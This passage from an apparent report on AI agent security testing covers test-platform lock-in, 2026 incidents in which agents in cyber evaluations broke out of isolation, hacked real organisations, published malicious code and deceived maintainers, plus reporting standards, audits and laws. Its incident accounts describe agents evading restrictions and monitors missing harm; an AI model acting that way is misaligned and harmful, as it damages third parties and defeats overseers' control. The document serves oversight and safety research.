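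Strands can test a group of agents together, but only if the deployer has built the whole group as a Strands system or connected the other agents itself. An independent tool is better suited to mixed systems. Promptfoo can connect to agents built with tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and it can operate a browser as a user would. In the invoice example, it could submit the false invoice at one end and check the payment instruction at the other. Few large companies will buy all their agents from one vendor, so the promise by Promptfoo's founders to keep supporting models from many companies matters to Frontier's own customers.

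### What it costs to change platforms

A company that builds its tests on a vendor's platform may find it hard to leave. Its staff will have written test cases, adjusted the judge to the company's rules and collected months of results for comparison. If another platform cannot import this work, the company has to start again or stay, and the vendor has little reason to make leaving easy.

OpenAI's customers have already had to move their tests once. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its hosted service for testing AI applications, on 30 November. Customers could no longer edit their existing tests after October. OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo as a replacement and published a guide to the move, but customers had to recreate each test by hand. They also had to recheck any judging model before relying on it, because its scores might differ in the new system. In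 *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, a customer called cboisen asked where to find an export button after failing to locate one.

If each test takes ten minutes to recreate and check, a company with 300 tests would need 50 hours. This is a nuisance, but hardly enough to keep a large company on a platform it wants to leave. Losing the comparison with earlier results may matter more, because the company could no longer easily tell whether a new version of its agent was worse than the last one.

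The move also made OpenAI's customers less dependent on its platform. Promptfoo keeps tests in ordinary files that a company can store with its own code and run anywhere, while Evals kept them in OpenAI's system. Frontier could reverse this if it is the only place customers can store their tests and reports. Before adopting any built-in test, a company can ask the vendor for an export of one complete test, including its attacks, grading rules and traces, and try to run it elsewhere.

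## What happens when a security test causes harm?

A security test can damage systems whose owners never agreed to take part. In 2026, agents reached real systems during OpenAI's in-house tests, in environments supplied by the testing company Irregular, and during tests at UK AISI. All the agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

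These exercises measure how well an agent attacks, not how well it resists prompt injection. But a prompt injection test also gives an agent working tools, and someone has to keep those tools away from real systems.

| | OpenAI | Irregular's environments | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | Developers and Irregular | A government institute |
| When | July 2026, after warning signs from May | From January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
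| Kind of failure | Agents broke out of a closed environment | Internet access left open by mistake | Internet access allowed on purpose, with too few limits |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | UK AISI's security team |
| Main changes | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, stricter isolation, rules for stopping a run | More log reviews at Irregular, requirements for Anthropic's partners | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, redesigned tests |

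### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. They were supposed to work without internet access or contact with each other, but they got around both restrictions and looked for answers on other companies' systems.

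Between 10 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026). Most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so the attack did not improve their scores.

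OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but the people leading the response did not know what the other team had seen in May. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access.

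Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later and connected the two events on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

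For these tests, OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that read its agents' reasoning. It now requires them whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also set clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

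OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, all in environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access in these environments, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

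In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model compromised a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April.

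In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and the agent had missed some. Anthropic found these in August while collecting traces for an independent investigation by METR, before that investigation had started. Anthropic then searched about 481 million traces and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

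The September report also makes the earlier incidents look worse, adding that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it gave too much weight to those statements. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 trace with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

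Newer models do better, but tests still need to be isolated. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as unreal. OpenAI's new requirement also depends on monitors that read a model's reasoning, so it may have the same weakness.

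### One underlying issue, several incidents

Other Irregular customers had similar problems. According to an August disclosure by OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Meta confirmed one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, though that doesn't mean Google's models reached anyone's systems.

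Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's stem from the same issue and are not materially separate incidents. It attributes the issue to a single test scenario, for which Irregular had invented a company name. Irregular's usual background check had missed a little-known website with that name, and models from several customers mistook the real site for their target.

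This explanation fits the matching name, which affected several developers. It cannot account for everything Anthropic reported, because Anthropic says each of its three incidents used a different scenario, and the malicious package had nothing to do with a company's name. The incidents shared an open internet connection. The cause matters to customers because Irregular could fix a faulty scenario by withdrawing it, but if the network was at fault, every test on it needs checking.

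Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. He also criticised Irregular for giving no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes, and no way for outsiders to check them. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

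Irregular has a reasonable explanation for not noticing sooner. Its logs are full of attacks because the models are supposed to attack something, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In Anthropic's first review, the rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Somebody who read 1,000 of those traces at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But Irregular could have found the fault without finding a harmful run, by having a simple program try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each test.

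### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

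UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not escape from anything. Its instructions listed which simulated networks the agents could attack, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits when the instructions were correct.

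The 10 runs give only a rough idea of how often this would happen again. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. What that one agent did may account for much of the total.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Out-Law. The team relied on general network monitoring because nobody was watching the test itself for actions outside its limits. Monitoring for such actions might have blocked the first one.

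UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and better-designed tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

### Why a shared supplier matters

No arrangement prevented the harm, and the number of known incidents is a poor guide to which is safest, because testers who don't look for incidents won't report any. Anthropic found four because it searched for them. None of the cases involved testing built into an agent platform, but such testing could also cause harm if a copy of the agent under test can still change real records.

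The cases do show how much a shared supplier changes the pattern of risk. Suppose four developers each build their own test environment, and each environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one developer is affected, but only a one in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they all use one supplier with the same 5% chance of a fault, there is a 5% chance that all four are affected at once. The expected number of affected developers is 0.2 a year under either arrangement.

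A supplier shared by several developers can spread a fault to all of them, but it can also warn the others when one finds it. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different supplier, OpenAI might have had to find the incident itself. This advantage depends on the supplier telling every customer, including those too small to attract press attention.

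Customers can also struggle to inspect a supplier's environment. Anthropic had the traces of its runs and could have checked the internet connection, yet it did not notice the fault for months. A business that buys a test and receives only a report has far less information. Even if it has agreed exactly which systems the tester can attack, it has to trust the supplier's claim that the agent cannot reach anything else.

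Better isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers can use the internet. Tests without safeguards are the most informative about a model and the most dangerous to run. OpenAI found that its agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A sensible compromise is to give an agent access to only the outside services that the test requires.

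### A right to hear about faults later

An opinion column in SC Media proposes that testers keep a dated record of each run's set-up, including the version of the environment, what the agent could reach on the network, the intended targets and which safeguards were on. If testers later discover a fault, they can use the record to identify the affected runs.

Suppose a customer has bought 3,000 runs, and the tester later learns that one version of its test environment had an open internet connection. If the records show that 400 of the customer's runs used that version, the tester can examine just those 400. Without records, the tester has to search all 3,000 for signs of trouble and may miss some, as Anthropic's first review did.

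The record has to describe what the agent could reach, not what the tester intended it to reach. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment was closed, so a record of their intentions would have been wrong. Testers would avoid this error by running a connection check before each test and saving the result.

The column also proposes a right to retrospective notice. According to the column, most contracts require the tester to notify a customer only if something goes wrong in that customer's own test. Under the proposed clause, the tester would also have to report a serious fault in any environment the customer had used, even if it was found during work for someone else. The customer could then ask which of its past runs were affected, whether the agents had contacted outside systems, and what the tester had not yet checked.

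The notices proposed in the column would cover only serious faults in a set-up the customer actually used, and would not name anyone else. Testers might otherwise object that the notices would reveal other customers' secrets or bury everyone in minor bug reports. These limits seem workable, because Irregular could tell OpenAI about its own runs without handing over Anthropic's traces. But Irregular's warning to OpenAI does not establish that its other customers have a right to one. The clause is currently a proposal, not a standard part of testing contracts.

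### Testing the isolation itself

Testers already use some forms of isolation testing. OpenAI is investing in automated attacks on the barriers around its own test environments. Partners must meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Voluntary government guidance now recommends similar measures.

Three US agencies, NIST (technical standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in 2026, using "super intelligence" to mean the most advanced AI. They recommend that testers assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a set-up. They also recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but that AI systems do so only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

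Before restarting agents after an incident, testers should check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI's experience in early July supports this advice. The company repaired the failed service and restarted the tests, but the agents found another way out within days.

Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends practising emergency shutdowns and warns against relying on instructions or a model's own safeguards to contain an agent. Telling Claude that it had no internet access did not contain it, because it was still connected.

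Each of these failures called for a different test. A connection check would have caught Irregular's mistake, but not the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. To find those, OpenAI would have needed skilled attackers working from inside the environment. UK AISI's connection was supposed to be open, so the useful test would have been whether the agent could do anything online beyond downloading its tools.

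### Telling victims and paying for the damage

All three groups notified people outside their organisations. Irregular says it ensured that the affected parties were notified, but does not say when or how many there were. How soon victims heard depended on how soon someone checked the test runs. Anthropic could not have told the victims of its January incident before August, when it found the run. A duty to notify victims within a few days of discovery would therefore help only if testers also had to monitor their runs or review them regularly.

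NIST, NSA and CISA recommend coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly after a control incident, which they define as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, even if an attacker gave the instruction. A prompt injection test that damaged a real system might therefore fall outside this definition, although existing rules on cybersecurity incidents could still apply. Testers would do better to notify the victim whether or not the definition applies, since the damage is the same.

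Liability is the least settled of the remedies. In the Anthropic cases, Irregular supplied an environment with an open connection, while Anthropic supplied the model, told it the connection was closed and ran it without the usual safeguards. Neither company checked whether the connection was closed. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible, which is a good attitude for preventing another incident but leaves open who will compensate victims. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer The Record's questions about whether any victims were considering legal action.

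A simple rule would require whoever ran the test to compensate the victim first, then allow them to recover part of the compensation from the supplier under their contract. The victim would not have to prove which company had misconfigured a network that outsiders cannot inspect. Developers would also have more reason to check a supplier before switching off a model's safeguards.

Heavy liability could discourage testers from looking for past incidents, particularly those the victims haven't noticed. Anthropic searched voluntarily, and each incident it found exposed it to possible claims. Lower penalties for testers that search their records and report promptly would reduce this problem, as long as victims still received full compensation.

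## What must be recorded so that others can check a security evaluation?

Suppose the vendor of an email assistant announces that prompt injection succeeds in 2% of attempts. Even if the figure is accurate, a customer may not be able to tell from it whether the assistant is safe to use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of how likely attackers with certain goals and resources are to succeed, under a certain definition of success. If the vendor leaves out these details, nobody can check the 2% or compare it with another figure.

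### What a reader needs to know about the 2%

The table lists a minimum record, with invented entries for a test in which 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant 4.2, with the exact model version, its settings and the system prompt |
| Tools and permissions | Reads mail and private files; sends mail without asking the user |
| Safeguards | Injection filter on; automatic account bans off |
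| Attack method | Testers developed attacks on 20 scenarios and measured them on 40 others |
| Attack budget | Two people for three weeks, who could see tool calls but not the model's reasoning |
| Attempts | 25 in each of the 40 scenarios, with separate results for each scenario |
| Judge | A program looks for mail to outside addresses; a person checked 200 verdicts and found one error |
| Exclusions | Testers repeated 30 runs in which the mail server failed |
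| Traces | The vendor keeps all of them for two years and shows them to customers on request |
| Changes since the test | New model version in May, not yet tested |

The settings in the first row include temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies from run to run. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Two tests can therefore have the same 2% average success rate for a single attempt and still imply different risks from an attacker who keeps trying.

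The judge's error rate matters most when few attacks succeed. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the judge counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, a perfectly secure assistant would also get a measured rate of 2%. If the judge counts 1.5% of failed attacks as successes and detects 90% of successful ones, a measured rate of 2% means the true rate is only about 0.6%. Small errors have this effect because most of the attacks the judge assesses have failed.

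Exclusions can change the result just as much. Suppose the assistant never opened the malicious email in 400 of the 1,000 attempts. The attack then succeeded in 2% of all attempts but 3.3% of the 600 in which the assistant opened the email. A vendor could defend either figure, as long as it said which it was using. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from a capability test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

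The precision of a 2% success rate depends on the number of attempts. One success in 50 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 11%, while 20 in 1,000 gives 1.2% to 3.1%. Even the second interval is too narrow if the attempts cover only a few scenarios, because 25 attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

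An outsider who has the raw traces can check the score without repeating the test. Suppose the vendor's judge missed 30 successful attacks, so the true rate is 5%. An outsider who reads 100 of the 980 supposed failures has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. The outsider has to pick the 100 at random, because a vendor that picked them could leave out doubtful cases.

### Two missing facts that reverse a comparison

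Now suppose a competitor reports that attackers succeeded in 10% of scenarios against its own assistant. The first assistant looks five times as safe, but the two tests differed in ways neither company mentioned. The first vendor counted single attempts and used a fixed list of known attacks, while the competitor gave its attackers 25 attempts at each scenario and let them revise their attacks after every failure.

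The number of attempts alone could reverse the ranking. If every scenario is equally hard, the formula for repeated attempts raises the first assistant's rate from 2% to about 40% after 25 attempts, compared with the competitor's 10%. If attacks instead always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate stays at 2% however often the attacker tries. Readers need the results for each scenario to know which case is closer to the truth.

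Even in that second case, stronger attacks could leave the first assistant with the worse result. In the CAISI tests that NIST published, the best attack written for the model succeeded about seven times as often as the best ready-made one. A similar increase would raise the success rate of attacks on the first assistant from 2% to about 15%.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mismatch to judging a new treatment by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three. Running more attempts would not fix the mismatch, just as adding more patients would not make the treatment comparison fair.

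### What existing guidance asks for

OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out the behaviour, and their checks on whether the result is valid. For a test of safeguards, it recommends the strongest credible attack by a defined adversary with a defined budget. Its example is a test of GPT-5.5 in which UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build software that kept the jailbreak in place through a long conversation and reused it for each forbidden request. Reporting only the wording of the jailbreak would have left out part of the attack.

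OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success when testers can repeat their attempts. If each attempt costs 5 cents and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $2.50 on average, which is very little to pay for a company's contracts.

The six items omit the judge's error rate, the complete traces and the tester's financial ties, and OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. OpenAI also warns, correctly, that testers with too large a budget may exaggerate a danger. But it benefits when testers of its models spend less, so the developer under test should not set the budget.

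*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Many of the criteria apply equally well to agent security, including those on the exact model version, the active safeguards, the effort spent trying to bypass them, the number of runs and the judge's agreement with human graders. The criteria also cover which scores would indicate danger and whether developers chose these before the test. A vendor that has promised to delay a release if more than 1% of attacks succeed can't easily raise the limit to 2% after seeing the results.

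Other parts of STREAM do not transfer. Comparing a model with human experts makes sense for laboratory knowledge but is less useful for deciding whether an email assistant is secure. STREAM was also written for fixed sets of questions rather than red teaming, so it has no criterion for how attackers adapt. McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

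*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to keep complete logs of both the model and the judge, and to label each run as a debugging, development or final run. With those labels, an auditor could more easily catch a vendor that ran five final tests and published the best one. The network's ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. The document covers automated tests that use existing questions and leaves out red teaming and tests of agents, though many of its practices apply to agents too.

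The network also recommends adjusting a test on one set of tasks and reporting results from another that the evaluators have not seen. In a security test, that means developing attacks on some scenarios and measuring them on others, as CAISI did. Otherwise the attacks may work only on the scenarios for which the testers wrote them.

| What a reader needs | OpenAI | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network |
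|---|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and permissions | Tools only | Tools only | Left to other guidance on agents |
| Attack budget | Attempts, time and cost | Effort spent on bypassing safeguards | Number of trials |
| Judge's errors | Not listed | Agreement with people or another judge | Agreement with people on a sample |
| Exclusions | Effect of refusals, cheating and similar problems on the score | Refusals and omitted questions | Settings that evaluators tried and discarded |
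| Complete traces | Not listed | One example question and answer | Evaluators keep them |

For agent security, the most serious gap is the failure to record the agent's permissions. Attacks may succeed 2% of the time against both an assistant that can only read mail and one that can also send it, but an attacker can do far more damage with the second. ISED fills another gap by asking evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer.

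### How much depends on the company's word

A complete record is of little use if the company that kept it was dishonest. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers, with very rough cost estimates. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | Access | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements are largely true | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
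| AAL-2 | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | Some model internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All model internals and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year |
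| AAL-4 | The company may cheat whenever it can | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

To check the 2%, an AAL-1 auditor would attack the assistant for a few weeks and compare the results with the vendor's account. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the vendor's tests, look for bad results the vendor had left out, and confirm that customers were using the version the vendor had tested. An AAL-3 auditor could watch the vendor's tests as they happened, so the vendor would struggle to hide one. At AAL-4, the auditor would also verify that nobody had altered the logs.

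In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could follow by the middle of the year. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on technology that is not ready. To rule out secret training runs, an auditor has to account for all of a company's computing power, which is hard to do reliably. Auditors also need secure environments where they can study a model without being able to steal it, and researchers have tried one promising system only on small models outside production. AAL-4 also requires proof that the chips and logging software are genuine, and probably government involvement.

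Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year. METR's team at Anthropic has unusually deep access, but the arrangement falls short of AAL-3 because the team cannot see the models' architecture.

An in-house report does not reach AAL-1, however good the testers' access, because nobody outside the company has checked it. A test by an outsider with an ordinary customer account does not reach it either, because an AAL-1 auditor can also compare versions and switch filters off. A black-box test with that extra access can reach AAL-1. The assurance level matters most for a claim such as "98% of attacks failed", which others cannot confirm by reproducing a single attack.

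A report generated by an agent platform can contain the most complete record, with every tool call, version number and permission. But the vendor's software wrote that record and the deployer ran the test, so without an outside check the report ranks with in-house reports, below AAL-1. It would be the easiest kind of report to improve, because an auditor could rerun a random sample of the attacks and check that the platform's log is complete.

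### What testers should keep secret

If testers published every attack, anyone could check their work, but criminals would have the attacks too. Because many attacks work on several companies' models, one that no longer works on the tested agent may still hijack a competitor's. Publication also makes the test less reliable, because developers can train their models on the published attacks, which lowers the success rate even if slightly different attacks still work. ISED warns that developers can use a published test to generate similar training material, so testers have to withhold a large part of the test to get much protection.

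Most of the record, including the number of attempts, the judge's error rate and the exclusions, is of almost no use to an attacker. A vendor may have good reasons to hide the attacks and the details of its filters, but these reasons don't justify publishing only the 2% figure.

An outside body can keep its attacks private and use them on many products. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it starts with models that interpret images as well as text. A tester can also use private attacks to check whether a developer has trained on public ones. Suppose the tester publishes a random half of its attacks. If 2% of the public attacks and 12% of the private ones succeed against the next version of an agent, the developer has probably trained on the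 public half.

Outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes, and the developer may still see the attacks when the tester sends them through the developer's API. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest adding marked text to the test, which could later show whether a model was trained on it.

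Delayed publication works well for an ordinary software flaw, because the tester can wait until the developer has fixed it. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a safe publication date is harder to choose. In the meantime, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the attack list, a short code that does not reveal the list but would no longer match if the list changed. When the tester later publishes the attacks, readers can use the hash to confirm that the weak ones have not been replaced.

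Another option is to give different readers different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and a standard public summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The auditor would confirm that the summary is fair. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and says so in the published report. ISED would share jailbreak methods only with developers and trusted bodies such as government institutes.

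Under these arrangements, the public relies on a few readers, who need enough time and skill to find mistakes. A regulator that files the report without studying it gives customers no extra protection. A large customer could protect itself better by asking for a random sample of traces under a confidentiality agreement.

### When a result should lapse

The 2% applies only to the version of the assistant that the vendor tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose its status when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system are material. Companies would have a reason to put off useful fixes if every prompt edit cancelled the certificate, but if only a new model did, an agent could be given the ability to make payments without losing its certificate.

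A workable rule would be to choose the new test based on what changed in the agent. After a change of model or wording, the deployer can rerun the saved attacks and let an attacker adapt them. A new tool or a wider permission requires new scenarios as well. If the assistant needed approval to send mail when the vendor tested it but no longer does, the vendor should stop advertising the 2% figure until someone has tested the new arrangement.

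Some changes happen without the deployer's knowledge. The International Network warns that a provider may run a model in a degraded form, for example after compressing it, and that average scores may not reveal this. A deployer could check for changes in security by making the same 200 attack attempts every week and ordering a full test if nine or more succeed. If the true success rate stayed at 2%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the rate rose to 6%, the first weekly check after that would have about an 85% chance of detecting the change.

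A result can also become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because attackers invent new techniques. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of conditions. For an agent that reads strangers' emails, it should expire in less than a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, and monitoring fast-changing ones, such as a system's configuration, continuously.

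## What do laws and contracts require?

AI laws that require testing mostly apply to the developers of the largest models. A business that connects an email assistant to its own files rarely has a specific legal duty to check whether a stranger's message can hijack the assistant, although a customer, certifier or insurer may require this check. The table lists the main AI rules in the EU and the US as of December 2026.

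| Rule, and whom it binds | Outside tester or auditor | Independence | What becomes public | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Not required | No definition | No test results | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice: developers that sign it | Required, with two exceptions | No financial, operational or management dependence | Summaries, where necessary | August 2025 |
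| California SB 53: large developers | Not required | No definition | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, role of outsiders | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: large developers | Not required | No definition | Much the same as in California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: large developers | Annual audit | No financial interest in the developer | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
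| California SB 813: auditors that want state approval | Voluntary | No control by the company, no fee that depends on the result | Auditors' methods and changes in their funding | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405: auditors of compliance with state law | Not required | No interest likely to impair objectivity | Register of auditors | January 2029 |
| White House Accord: six companies | Promised | No definition | Nothing specified | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

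### The EU's duty of adversarial testing

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, which include carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk. The developer's own staff can do all of this work, since the Act's list of required documents refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing.

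The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is stricter. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it promise to have independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is for a developer that started looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

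The second exception is realistic because there are few qualified evaluators. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered only a week of access and no right to publish. The Code would work better if developers that used this exception had to disclose the terms they had offered.

Both the Act and the Code address systemic risks, and the Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A planted instruction that makes an assistant forward one company's contracts would not normally count as a systemic risk. The Act also has security rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but they don't cover an ordinary email assistant.

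### California, New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. California and New York do not require developers to use outside evaluators, but readers of a developer's report can see whether it did.

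Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, and that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of any documents it published with redactions, according to Wilson Sonsini.

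Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, summarises the independence rule as a ban on any financial interest in the developer. This presumably stops auditors from owning shares in the developer but not from charging it a fee, since the developer hires them. An auditor may therefore still want to be rehired the following year. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

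Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers all the developer's obligations under the law and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks, which is narrower and probably closer to the text. On that reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. For example, if the developer promises in its framework to attack each new agent with planted emails before release, the auditor can ask for the results, but if the framework doesn't mention such tests, the auditor has nothing to check. The audit will also depend heavily on in-house evidence, though an outsider will finally see all of it.

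### California's rules for auditors

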